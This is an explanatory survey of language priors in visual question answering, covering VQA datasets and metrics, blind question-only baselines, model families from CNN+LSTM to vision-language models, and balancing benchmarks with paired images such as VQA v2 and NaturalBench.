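# Language Priors in Visual Question Answering Across Model Families

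## What visual question answering is and what a language prior is

In visual question answering (VQA), a computer system takes an image and a question about it in ordinary language, and returns an answer. The question may concern an object, a color, a count, a place or a reason. In *Visual Question Answering*, a review of the early work, Kafle and Kanan (2016) say the most immediate use is helping blind and visually impaired people. They also treat VQA as a test of computer vision, since a system that could answer arbitrary questions about images as well as people do would arguably have solved much of the field. But VQA tests vision only if a high score requires the image, and often it doesn't, because many questions have a usual answer that a system can learn from the wording alone.

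### The task and its score

Most of the early research uses VQA v1, the dataset that Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced in *VQA*. Its main part has 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and a smaller part uses clip-art scenes. Crowd workers wrote three questions for each image, and ten other workers answered each question with a brief phrase. About 89% of the answers are a single word.

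One photograph shows a dog eating from a bowl on the floor, with the question "Where is the dog?" Kafle and Kanan list the ten answers. Two people wrote "on floor". The other eight each wrote something different, including "floor", "inside", "by his food" and "feeding station". The dataset's metric gives a system's answer the score

accuracy = min(n/3, 1),

where n is the number of people who gave exactly that answer. "On floor" therefore earns 2/3, "inside" earns 1/3 and "kitchen" earns nothing. No answer to this question can earn full marks. The scoring program strips capitals, punctuation and articles before it compares answers, but "floor" and "on floor" remain different strings.

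Published machine scores involve one more step, in which the program leaves out each of the ten people in turn, applies the formula to the remaining nine, and averages the results. For "on floor", eight of the ten rounds keep both matching people and two keep only one, so the final score is 0.6. An answer that three people gave gets 0.9, and an answer that four or more gave gets 1.

When people disagree, the metric gives credit for more than one answer. If eight people answer "yes" and two answer "no", the plain formula still gives "no" 0.67. Kafle and Kanan found that answering "yes" to every yes/no question scores 71%, although "yes" is the majority answer to only 58% of them. A VQA score is thus not quite the share of questions a system gets right, and it somewhat overstates how often common answers are correct. People who see the image score about 83%.

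### The model families

Most early models treat VQA as a choice from a fixed list. Agrawal and colleagues took the 1,000 most common answers, which cover about 83% of all answers in their training data, and had the model assign a probability to each. The model families differ mainly in how they combine the image and the question.

The simplest model combines a CNN, a network for recognizing images, with an LSTM, a network that processes words in order. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and a classifier picks the answer. The CNN's list summarizes the whole image, so small details are easily lost. *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2015) presents a model, SAN, that divides the image into 196 regions, uses the question to weight them, then repeats the weighting with a refined query.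 For "what are sitting in the basket on a bicycle", the first round gives more weight to bicycles and baskets, and the second narrows to the dogs.

In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) built a different network for each question. In a neural module network (NMN), a grammar parser reduces "what color is the truck" to color(truck), and the system connects a module that locates trucks to one that names colors. In *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding*, Fukui, Park and colleagues (2016) changed how the image and question are merged. Their method, multimodal compact bilinear pooling (MCB), approximates the product of every number representing the image with every number representing the question. Doing this directly would take 12.5 billion weights, so MCB projects the result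 into 16,000 dimensions. MCB won the 2016 VQA challenge.

Pretrained transformers learn from captioned images before they are trained on any VQA data. In *ViLBERT*, Lu, Batra and colleagues (2019) pretrained a model with separate image and text streams that exchange information at certain layers. They used about 3.1 million image-caption pairs, then fine-tuned the model to choose among 3,129 answers. In *Align before Fuse*, Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) presented ALBEF, which encodes image and text separately and then fuses them through attention layers. One training loss uses the encoders' outputs from before the fusion layers and pushes matching pairs toward similar representations. The model trains on this loss and the losses on the fused output at the same time.

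Vision-language models (VLMs), such as Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision 1.5, are the current family. A VLM usually starts from a pretrained language model and generates its answer as text, so its language prior can come from the vast amount of text used in pretraining as well as from question-answer pairs.

### The prior and its size in VQA v1

A language prior is the probability of each answer given the question alone, written P(A|Q), as a model learns it from training data. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) points out that balancing the overall answer frequencies, P(A), would not remove language priors. Questions that begin "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes" 98% of the time, and questions that begin "Is the man standing" have the answer "no" 69% of the time. Even if a dataset contained equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, a model could still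 use the wording of a question to predict which was more likely.

Researchers usually estimate the prior by question type, meaning the question's opening words, because most full questions recur too rarely to give useful counts. One exception is "What color are the trees?", which Kafle and Kanan found 73 times in VQA v1. The majority answer was "green" in 70 of those cases. The table gives figures for broader question types, all from Goyal and colleagues except the one for "white", which comes from *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015).

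| Question begins | Usual answer | How well it does |
|---|---|---|
| "What sport is" | "tennis" | right for 41% of questions |
| "How many" | "2" | right for 39% of questions |
| "What color are the" | "white" | right for 23% of questions |
| "Do you see a" | "yes" | scores 87% |

The last figure is a score under the VQA metric, which gives partial credit, rather than a count of questions. The measure also matters for "2", which Agrawal and colleagues put at 26% of the answers to number questions, well below 39%. The figures probably differ because one counts individual answers and the other counts questions for which "2" is acceptable. The skew is large by either measure, and such skews let a network answer almost half of VQA v1 correctly from the question alone.

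### Where the skew comes from

A language prior consists partly of knowledge about the world. *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) examined the guesses of a model that did not use the image and found that some reflected common sense, such as that cabinets are usually brown and that chairs typically stand in front of tables. Other guesses had little to do with common sense. The model answered "11" to "How many bottles are on the desk?" It answered "6" to a question about burner knobs because the same question had appeared in training, about another image, with "6" as its only answer. P(A|Q) includes both kinds of guess without distinguishing between them.

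A second source is that workers wrote the questions while looking at the image, and people tend to ask about what they can see. Zhang and colleagues identified this effect, known as visual priming bias, and gave the example "Is there a clock tower in the picture?", which people ask only about pictures that contain a clock tower. The bias can also run toward "no". In the clip-art part of VQA v1, all 22 questions that began "are there leaves on" came out as "no", with a score of 98%. Many scenes had trees in full leaf, but people asked about leaves only when they were missing.

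Agrawal and colleagues had tried to prevent such questions by instructing workers to stump a "smart robot" and ask only questions that need the image. The clock tower question follows that instruction, since a person does need to look at the image to answer it. But the worker's decision to ask it already gives information about the answer, and no rule about individual questions can prevent that.

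*Visual Dialog* (2016) reports that hiding the image from questioners reduced this bias. They asked questions to build up a mental picture of the scene. The task and the mix of questions also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding the image.

The available images also skew the answers. The answer to "Is it raining?" is always "no" in the clip-art scenes because the clip-art library contains no rain. The 41% for "tennis" presumably results partly from which photographs COCO includes.

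### Why training rewards the prior in every family

Training adjusts a model so that it gives high probability to the answers people gave. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, the average of −log p(answer). Suppose a model makes no use of the image. The lowest penalty it can reach is H(A|Q), the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the question is known, and it reaches that value exactly when its output equals P(A|Q). With V for the image, the total uncertainty about answers splits into three parts:

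H(A) = I(A;Q) + I(A;V|Q) + H(A|Q,V).

The first term is how much the question alone tells us about the answer. The second is how much the image adds once the question is known, and the third is the uncertainty that remains given both, such as from disagreement among annotators. Any model whose output depends on the question can learn the information in the first term, whether it multiplies vectors, weights image regions or runs a transformer. ViLBERT's fine-tuning loss scores each answer separately, but the best output without the image is still the average target for each answer given the question.

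For "Is there a clock" questions, the image can add little information beyond the prior. If 98% of the answers are "yes" and the rest are "no", a model that has learned the prior is left with about 0.14 bits of uncertainty per question, 86% less than the 1 bit it would have if both answers were equally likely. Even perfect vision could remove only that 0.14 bits, and the model would have to learn to recognize clocks to do so.

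A model can learn more than the prior, since the second term also rewards use of the image. But Goyal and colleagues argue that regularities in language tend to be simpler to learn. The usual evaluation then hides the model's reliance on them. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, observe that when training and test questions come from the same distribution, a model that has memorized the common answers still does acceptably on the test.

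Even neural module networks, whose modules operate on the image and whose parser discards much of the question, have a language prior. Andreas and colleagues deliberately added an LSTM that predicts answers from the question, and combined its output with that of the modules. They did this partly because the parser reduces "what is flying?" and "what are flying?" to the same form, though one calls for "kite" and the other for "kites". They also wanted the model to have sensible expectations when the image is poor.

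### A prior that exists, a model that uses it, and a mistake

The figures for "tennis" and "2" show that a prior is available in the dataset, but they don't measure any model's behavior.

Ordinary accuracy doesn't show whether a given model uses the prior. A model that answers "tennis" to a photograph of a tennis match may have detected the racket and the net, or it may have responded to the words "What sport is", and its score is the same either way. Distinguishing these cases requires changing the image or the distribution of answers so that the two cases produce different outputs.

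Using the prior is sometimes part of understanding the question rather than an error. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues note that a question conveys both what to look for and what sort of answer would make sense, so a model that rules out "two" as the color of a plate is working properly. They fault a model that learns that plates are usually white and then relies on that more than on the plate in the picture.

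Even a preference among colors can be right. By Bayes' rule,

P(A|Q,V) ∝ P(V|A,Q) × P(A|Q),

so the best possible answer weighs the evidence of the image against the prior. Andreas and colleagues give the case of a bear in a missing or low-quality image, where "brown" is a reasonable guess and "green" is not. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten bears in such questions are brown and the rest are black. If a dim photograph is three times as likely to come from a black bear as from a brown one, "brown" is still the better answer, at odds of three to one. If a clear photograph favors black by a thousand to one, "brown" is a mistake, and a model that gives it has put too much weight on the prior or got too little out of the image. Those are different faults with different remedies, although the wrong answer looks the same.

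The right weight also depends on who is asking, because the rule gives the best answer only if the prior fits the questions the system will receive. Sighted annotators asked about leaves because the leaves were missing, so a prior learned from their questions may be wrong for a blind user who asks because they don't know the answer.

The same caution applies to current models. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) tested five VLMs on text completions, which human reviewers accepted if they fitted both the image and the text. Across 2,839 items, the two Gemma 3 models were less likely to produce a correct completion when the linguistic prior was stronger (coefficients of −1.74 for the 4B model and −1.91 for the 12B model). This association across the test items does not identify which wrong completions the prior caused, or how often the same prior led to a right one.

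## Measuring how well the question alone predicts the answer

Researchers measure a language prior by training a model that never receives the image, called a blind baseline, and scoring it like any other model. They built several for VQA v1, ranging from one that always gives the same answer to a neural network.

### Blind baselines on VQA v1

The weakest baseline uses only the overall answer frequencies, P(A), so it answers "yes" to every question. Goyal and colleagues found that it scores 27.4% on the validation set. A better baseline gives the most common training answer for each question type, such as "tennis" for every question that begins "What sport", and scores 35.1%.

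A nearest-neighbor baseline uses the whole question rather than only its opening words. For each test question, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues found the four most similar training questions, chose the one whose image most resembled the test image, and copied its most common answer. This small use of the image means the baseline isn't strictly blind. On test-dev, a portion of the test set, it scored 42.7%, against 37.5% for the question-type baseline. (Scores on test-dev are two or three points higher than on validation, probably because the models also train on the validation questions.) The gain comes mostly from questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers, where the score rises from 9.4% to 21.9%. For example, "What color is the banana?" and "What color is the sky?" have the same opening words but different usual answers. On number questions, copying a neighbor scores 24.4%, lower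 than the 35.8% from giving the question type's most common answer.

The strongest of these baselines, scoring 48.2% on validation, is an LSTM that processes the whole question. It learns from all the training pairs, so it can combine evidence from many questions instead of copying the answer to one. Word order contributes little. On test-dev, a network that received the words as an unordered set, with extra inputs for the first three words, scored 48.1%, while a one-layer LSTM scored 48.8% and a two-layer LSTM 50.4%. Even when a language-only model answers wrongly, its answer is usually of the right kind. *Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models* (2018) reports that such a model gave a plausible answer to 88% of 200 questions sampled from VQA v2, the 2017 successor of VQA v1.

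Agrawal, Batra and colleagues compared blind and sighted models on the VQA v1 validation set and split the scores by kind of answer:

| Model | All (%) | Yes/no (%) | Number (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answer for the question type | 35.1 | 71.3 | 31.9 | 8.9 |
| Question-only LSTM | 48.2 | 79.1 | 33.7 | 28.8 |
| The same LSTM with the image | 54.4 | 79.8 | 33.9 | 40.5 |
| MCB | 61.0 | 81.6 | 34.6 | 52.2 |

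Goyal and colleagues measured an accuracy of 60.4% for MCB, the model that won the 2016 VQA challenge. The blind LSTM's 48.2% is about 80% of that. It gets about 97% of MCB's score on yes/no and number questions, but only 55% on the rest. The overall scores don't show that almost all the benefit of the image is on those remaining questions.

The 80% figure is measured from zero, but answering "yes" to every question already scores 27.4%. From that baseline, the LSTM covers 63% of the distance to MCB. MCB also used a stronger image network and chose among 3,000 answers instead of 1,000, so the 12-point gap does not measure the value of vision alone. The winning challenge entry combined seven MCB models, some trained with extra data, and scored 66.7% on test-dev. The blind LSTM's 50.4% is 76% of that. None of these ratios measures the share of MCB's correct answers that came from the prior,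 because MCB may have used the image on questions that a blind model also gets right.

### People who answer without the image

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues also asked people to answer the questions without seeing the images. The participants scored 40.8%, about ten points below the trained LSTM. On a subset of 3,000 questions, people scored 57.5% when they read a one-sentence caption in place of the image, and 83.3% when they saw the image. So a general description of the scene recovers less than half of the accuracy people lose without the image.

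On yes/no questions, participants who saw only the question scored 67.6%, below the 70.8% they would have scored by always answering "yes". A breakdown by question type for the network that ignores most word order helps explain this.

| Question begins | Model, question only (%) | Model with image (%) | People, question only (%) | People with image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there" | 86.5 | 86.4 | 72.5 | 96.4 |
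| "How many" | 43.8 | 40.3 | 30.5 | 86.3 |
| "What color" | 33.4 | 43.5 | 28.7 | 86.1 |
| "What sport" | 38.0 | 81.1 | 17.9 | 95.6 |
| "Why" | 16.2 | 13.9 | 11.8 | 21.5 |

The model had trained on hundreds of thousands of answered questions from the same process that produced the test, so it could learn the effects of visual priming bias, such as "Is there" questions usually having the answer "yes". The participants had only their general knowledge and couldn't know how often COCO photographs show tennis. Their guesses about colors, numbers and even yes or no were distributed differently from the true answers. Exact-match scoring probably widened the gap, since the model picks from a list of the dataset's most common answers, while people typed whatever phrase came to mind.

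The same thing happened on DAQUAR, a smaller dataset about indoor scenes. *Ask Your Neurons* reports 17.2% for a question-only model and about 7% for people who answered without seeing the images. Adding the image raised the model's score only to 19.4%, while people who saw the image reached 50.2%.

The human score is therefore closer to a measure of common sense than of P(A|Q). The LSTM's ten-point lead over people on VQA v1 roughly indicates how much it learned about this dataset rather than about the world.

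### Simple models and multiple-choice answers

In multiple-choice questions, a model can also draw information from the answer options. Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, built a deliberately simple system to find out how much this matters. The system takes an image, a question and one candidate answer, and estimates the probability that the three belong together, instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers. It averages the word vectors of the question and of the answer, joins them to a vector for the whole image, and passes the result through a network with one hidden layer. It has no attention mechanism and ignores word order.

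Their main test was Visual7W, a dataset in which each question has four options and guessing scores 25%. People score 96%. The simple model scored as follows with different inputs:

| Inputs to the model | Accuracy on Visual7W (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 52.9 |
| Options and question | 58.5 |
| Options and image | 63.8 |
| Options, question and image | 67.1 |

Given only the candidate answers, the model was right more than half the time, slightly outperforming an earlier LSTM that used the question and image (52.1%). When it was also given the question and image, it beat MCB with attention (62.2%). On the multiple-choice version of VQA v1, which has 18 options per question, it scored 65.2%, roughly level with the basic version of MCB and below the best one.

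The model learned patterns in the options that were mostly specific to the dataset. When Jabri and colleagues trained it on VQA v1 with the options and question and tested it on Visual7W, accuracy fell from 58.5% to 41.1%. With the options and image, accuracy fell from 63.8% to 29.4%, close to guessing, even though both datasets use COCO photographs. General knowledge about which answers make sense should have transferred better.

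Jabri and colleagues concluded that current VQA systems were not significantly better than systems designed to exploit dataset biases. Their results support a narrower claim. The blind version of their simple model beat some published systems that used the image, but MCB beat the blind version by almost four points, and adding the image to the simple model raised its accuracy by 8.6 points. The image also helped more with some types of question than others. On questions about actions, the full model scored 77% and the blind version 63%, but on counting they scored 56% and 55%. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between the two explanations Jabri and colleagues offered for why elaborate models did no better than theirs. Either the top systems were the ones that exploited biases best, or all the early systems were too weak for the task and reached the same limit.

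Kafle and Kanan concluded from these results that a VQA system should be able to work without receiving the possible answers as input. Multiple choice lets a system judge which option looks right instead of answering the question.

### What a blind score leaves open

Like the skewed answer counts, a blind model's score shows how well a dataset's answers can be predicted without the images, but it doesn't show how a model that sees the images answers. The score depends on the dataset, so the same LSTM gets 43.0% on VQA v2, where most questions have two images with different answers, and 16.0% on VQA-CP v2, where the common answers differ between training and test.

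This limit is clearest in a text-only task, natural language inference, where a system decides whether a premise supports, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, found that a model given only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time, against 91% for a model given both sentences. They then took examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had got right, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep giving the old label. The full model gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, but in only 42% for the sixth, from "neutral" to "entailment". It had mostly learned to use the premise, even though its training data often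 made the premise unnecessary. VQA models might behave differently, but a blind baseline can't show whether they do.

A dataset with a low blind score can still contain trivial patterns. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that some patterns are visible only in the full input. In one group of natural language inference examples, the premise mentions a camera, the hypothesis is about a crying child, and the label is "contradiction". A model could learn that pairing without understanding either sentence, and a hypothesis-only baseline would not reveal it. Similarly, a VQA model could answer "surfing" whenever a question about sport comes with an image containing a lot of blue water.

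Trained blind baselines remain useful for current benchmarks, many of which have only a test set. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that splits the test set into parts, usually five. A text-only language model is fine-tuned on the questions and answers in all but one part and scored on the remaining one, and the process repeats until every question has a score. Subtracting the score the model had before fine-tuning separates the patterns it learned in the benchmark from what it already knew. Fine-tuning added 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, which covers space and objects in videos, and 13.1 on the image benchmark CV-Bench. It added nothing on MMMU, which requires specialist knowledge, even though GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU without the image.

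A blind test without training would underestimate how well the question alone predicts the answer. The language model began at about 25% on both the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench and the MMStar benchmark, but fine-tuning added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and only 5.4 on MMStar. Brown and colleagues state that their method audits the data, not any model.

### Shortening and altering the question

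To study a model that takes an image as input, researchers have to give it the image and then change something. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) did this with three models on the VQA v1 validation set: a CNN+LSTM (54.1% accuracy), a model with attention over both the image and the question (57.0%), and MCB (60.4%).

One test kept the image but cut the question short. Given only the first half of the words, the CNN+LSTM gave the same answer as it did to the full question 40% of the time, the attention model 49% and MCB 45%. With half the question, the CNN+LSTM reached 68% of its full-question accuracy, the attention model 74% and MCB 67%. For "How many different directions are the benches facing?", where the correct answer was 3, the CNN+LSTM output "2" after the words "How many" and kept the same output as the rest of the question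 was added.

The test shows that the models make little use of the end of the question, but it doesn't show that they ignore the image. They still had the picture, and "What sport" plus a photograph of a tennis match is enough to answer correctly without relying on the prior. For the benches, the models probably did rely on the prior.

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, looked at individual words. They used an attention model with 61.1% accuracy on VQA v1 and a method called integrated gradients, which divides the credit for an answer among the words of the question. Let F be the probability the model gives to its answer, x the question's word vectors, and x′ an empty question with the same image. The credit for component i is

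IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The formula moves gradually from the empty question to the real one and adds up how much each component changes the probability along the way. The components' credits sum to F(x) − F(x′), the probability with the real question minus the probability with the empty one.

Words such as "what", "how", "there" and "doing" received most of the attribution, and nouns often received very little. The model correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", but it gave the same answer to "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building". When Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun such as "childhood" or "tweet", the model kept its answer on 75.6% of the questions it had originally got right. Adding generic words could also make it fail. Putting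 "in not many words" before each question cut accuracy to 32.5%, and only 19% of answers survived all three of the prefixes they designed this way. With three other prefixes, such as "tell me", 46.9% survived.

They also deleted words from every question. When they kept only the word "color", leaving questions without it empty, the model retained more than half of its original accuracy. When they emptied every question, it retained 44.3%, which they took as a sign that it relied largely on the image. That reading is doubtful, because 44.3% of the original 61.1% accuracy is about 27%, and answering "yes" to everything scores 27.4% on the same validation set. The "color" result is less striking than it sounds for a similar reason. About 9% of questions begin "What color", and a simple model with access to the image scores around 44% on them. Those questions therefore contribute about four points,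 which added to the 27% gives 31%, half of the original accuracy.

Their explanation of the model's behavior is more convincing. They suspect that the model uses generic words to determine the type of answer, then chooses among the few answers of that type that the image suggests. Kafle and Kanan found a similar dependence on cue words in the MCB ensemble that won the challenge. It named the sport in a photograph 86.4% of the time when they asked "What sport are they playing?", 78% for "What are they playing?" and 33.6% for "What are they doing?" The last figure may understate the model's ability, since "playing" is a reasonable answer to the third question.

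### Changing the image

The more direct test of a language prior is to hold the question fixed and change the image. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh found 263 questions in VQA v1 that are each paired with at least 25 validation images. For 56% of these questions, the CNN+LSTM gave the same answer for at least half the images. The figure was 42% for the attention model and 40% for MCB.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the correct answer stays the same. For "What color are the trees?", a perfect model would answer "green" for 96% of the images. The paper gives the example of "What covers the ground?", which people asked only when the answer was snow. When the models repeated an answer on just over half the images, their accuracy was 56%, 60% and 73%, each higher than the model's overall score. The authors acknowledge that this behavior is in a sense correct, given what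 the training objective rewards.

They also measured how far each correct answer was, in meaning, from the answers to the most similar training examples. Accuracy fell as this distance grew, with correlations of −0.62 for the CNN+LSTM and the attention model and −0.47 for MCB. For example, the CNN+LSTM answered incorrectly when asked the color of green safety cones in a photograph. Its training data included questions about the color of cones, but the answer there was "orange". The correlation doesn't prove that the prior caused such errors, because unusual answers may also be harder to recognize in the image.

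Kafle and Kanan used COCO's object labels to build a test with equal numbers of images for "yes" and "no". They asked the MCB ensemble, in three wordings, whether there was a person in the picture. It scored 47% across 115,542 questions, compared with 83% on the yes/no questions of VQA v1. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 50%. Kafle and Kanan thought the likely cause was severe bias in the training data rather than an inability of MCB to learn the task.

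## Pairing each question with two images that need different answers

If nearly every banana in a dataset is yellow, a model can learn to answer "yellow" without using the image. One remedy is to add a second image for which the same question has a different answer. Researchers tried this first with clip-art scenes, which people can edit, and then with photographs.

### Why the balance must hold for each question

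Answers need to be balanced for each question, P(A|Q), as well as across the dataset, P(A). A model can still learn the usual answer to each question even if the dataset has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers overall.

Suppose two images are paired with the same question but have different correct answers. A blind model receives only the question, so it gives the same answer for both images and can be right about at most one. If every question has such a pair, a blind model can get at most 50% of individual items right and can never get a whole pair right.

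### Editing clip-art scenes

Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to the yes/no questions in the clip-art part of VQA v1. They showed workers a scene and a question, and asked them to flip the answer by changing the scene as little as possible. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. The question still had to make sense afterwards, so a worker couldn't change the answer to "Is the woman sitting on the couch?" by deleting the woman, but could make her stand up.

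About a fifth of the resulting test set still lacked a partner with the opposite answer. For 6% of the test set, the clip-art library made the change impossible. For another 15%, the most common answer from ten people didn't match the one the scene's creator had intended.

The table compares a blind model with two models that use the scene. One receives a summary of the whole scene, and the other receives details of the objects the question mentions. All figures are percentages.

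| Model | Original test, trained on original data | Balanced test, trained on original data | Balanced test, trained on balanced data | Whole pairs right, trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 78.9 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 0 |
| Whole scene | 78.5 | 65.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 |
| Objects in the question | 79.2 | 68.1 | 74.7 | 34.7 |

On the original test, the three models' accuracies are within a point of each other, which gives no evidence that the scene helps. On the balanced test, the whole-scene model still does no better than the blind one after training on the original data, but leads it by almost eight points after training on balanced data.

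The blind model scores above 50% partly because the VQA metric gives credit to both answers when people disagree, and partly because some scenes have no partner. Neither affects the pair results in the last column, because Zhang and colleagues excluded scenes without a partner and counted a pair only if the model answered correctly for both scenes. The best model scores 74.7% on single items and gets about a third of pairs right.

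### Finding pairs of photographs

Workers couldn't edit photographs in the same way, so Goyal and colleagues looked for existing ones. For each image in VQA v1, they used an image-recognition network to find the 24 most similar COCO images. A worker saw these 24 with the question and its original answer, and picked one for which the question made sense but the answer was different. For "What is the woman doing?", the new image had to contain a woman. Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen image, and their most common answer became the new image's answer, A′. This added about 479,000 image-question pairs, giving VQA v2 roughly 1.1 million, nearly twice as many as VQA v1.

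For 22% of the questions, workers reported that none of the 24 images was suitable. Sometimes the object the question asked about was so small that similar-looking images didn't contain it. In other cases the required answer was rare, such as a color other than yellow for a banana. Goyal and colleagues doubted that a longer list of candidates would solve this entirely, because COCO may contain no image for which the answer to "Is the woman flying?" is "yes".

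In about 9% of cases, the new workers' most common answer matched the original, because people disagreed or the first worker had made a mistake. That leaves roughly 70% of the original questions with a second image that has a different answer. The banana example suggests that pairing tends to fail where the prior is strongest. Later researchers tried to fill this gap with synthetic images made to contradict expectations. The unpaired questions remain in VQA v2 with their original images.

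Even so, the answers became much less predictable. Entropy is higher when answers are spread more evenly, and Goyal and colleagues found that the entropy within each question type rose by 56% on average. Among questions that begin "What sport", "baseball" slightly overtook "tennis", and the two together made up a smaller share of the answers.

### What happened to the models

Goyal and colleagues then tested a blind LSTM and three models that use the image. HieCoAtt attends to both the image and the question. The figures are percent accuracy on the validation sets.

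| Model | Trained and tested on v1 | Trained on v1, tested on v2 | Trained on part of v2 (about the size of v1), tested on v2 | Trained on all of v2, tested on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.4 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Question-only LSTM | 48.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 | 43.0 |
| LSTM with the image | 54.4 | 47.6 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 54.6 |
| MCB | 60.4 | 54.2 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

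Every model trained on v1 loses six to seven points when tested on v2, and the blind model loses as much as the others. These averages understate the effect because only about 93,000 of the 214,000 v2 validation items are new, and the rest come unchanged from v1. The models must therefore score 14 to 16 points lower on the new images than on the old ones. The losses are concentrated in yes/no questions, where MCB drops by 10.8 points, compared with 3.3 on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers.

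Goyal and colleagues took the drop as confirmation that the models had been exploiting language priors. The other three models' leads over the blind model hardly change, as one would expect if they had lost only what they gained from the prior. MCB's lead, for example, is 12.2 points on v1 and 12.8 on v2. But the new images were chosen to resemble the old ones, so they may also be harder to tell apart. This could explain some of the other models' losses, though not the blind model's.

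Retraining helps separate the two explanations. When the models train on a portion of v2 about the size of v1, those that use the image gain 1.6 to 1.9 points, while the blind model gains 0.1. The models that use the image therefore learned something image-dependent from the balanced data. But they regained less than a third of the points they had lost, so the result doesn't show how much of the remaining loss came from harder images.

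### Why a blind model still scores 43%

A blind model trained on all of v2 reaches 43.0%, only about five points below its score on v1. The drop is small partly because even perfect pairing would let the model get one image in each pair right. The pairing is also far from perfect, since questions keep their usual answers when they have no partner or when the new image turned out to have the same answer as the old one.

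The blind LSTM's accuracy also varies by question type. On one of the v2 test sets, it scores 44.3% overall but 67.0% on yes/no questions. Answering "yes" every time scores 26.0% overall and 61.2% on yes/no questions, so these make up about two-fifths of the test and account for about 28 of the blind model's 44 points. As with the clip-art scenes, the VQA metric raises the yes/no score above 50% when annotators disagree.

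Any language prior that remains in v2 still helps on the test set, because the training and test sets have similar answer statistics. VQA-CP, a later rearrangement of the data, removes that advantage by making the common answers differ between training and test. Balancing did increase the benefit of using the image. With full training on v2, MCB leads the blind model by 16.1 points, compared with 12.2 on v1.

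### Scoring whole pairs

A blind model's 43% is much less of a problem if a model gets credit only for answering correctly on both images. Goyal and colleagues calculated this score for HieCoAtt. After training on v1, it got both answers right in 13.5% of pairs and gave identical answers in 59.9%. After training on v2, it answered about 55% of single items correctly, but got both answers right in only 17.7% of pairs and gave identical answers in 49.4%.

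Pairing two questions about one image is a weaker test. Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, generated pairs such as whether a car is above or below a skateboard, where one answer is "yes" and the other "no". They collected pairs that the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B had apparently got wrong, and trained classifiers on the question text alone. On held-out pairs of this kind, the classifiers got both answers right 73.2% of the time. A blind model can give the two questions different answers because they are worded differently, but it can't do so when the same question is asked about two images.

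### NaturalBench

Some benchmarks for VLMs again had skewed answers. In MME, the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5% of the time. *NaturalBench* (2024) returned to paired images and automated much of the work. It used CLIP and similar models, which score how well a caption fits an image, to find pairs of photographs whose captions the models confused. ChatGPT then used the two captions to write questions with a different answer for each image. Two people checked every item against the image, and the researchers kept it only if both agreed on the answer.

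The English part has 7,600 items in groups of four. Each group combines two images with two questions. Every question has two possible answers, and the correct one changes between the images. Besides ordinary accuracy, the benchmark reports a question score, which requires the right answer to one question on both images, and a group score, which requires all four answers in a group to be right. A model that ignores the images gets 50% on single items and zero on the question and group scores. Random guessing gets 25% on the question score and 6.3% on the group score.

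These scores also reveal how often a model repeats itself. With two possible answers, a model is right about exactly one of the two images whenever it gives the same answer to both. If a is its accuracy on single items, q its question score and r the share of questions on which it repeats its answer, then

a = q + r/2, so r = 2(a − q).

The last column of the table applies this formula. The scores for people, BLIP-2 and the three closed models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o) come from *NaturalBench*. The rest come from *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (Gu, Leong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 open models.

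| | Single items (%) | Both images right (%) | All four right (%) | Same answer to both images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 92.1 | 6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 55.1 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 47.3 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 39.6 | 34 |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.8 | 60.8 | 36.2 | 38 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.0 | 55.3 | 25.3 | 41 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.8 | 52.0 | 25.8 | 46 |
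| BLIP-2 (3B) | 56.2 | 14.0 | 2.1 | 84 |

The closed models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since. o3 trails people by 11 points on single items and by 37 on whole groups. BLIP-2 beats random guessing on single items but falls below it on pairs, because it gives the same answer for both images on 84% of the questions.

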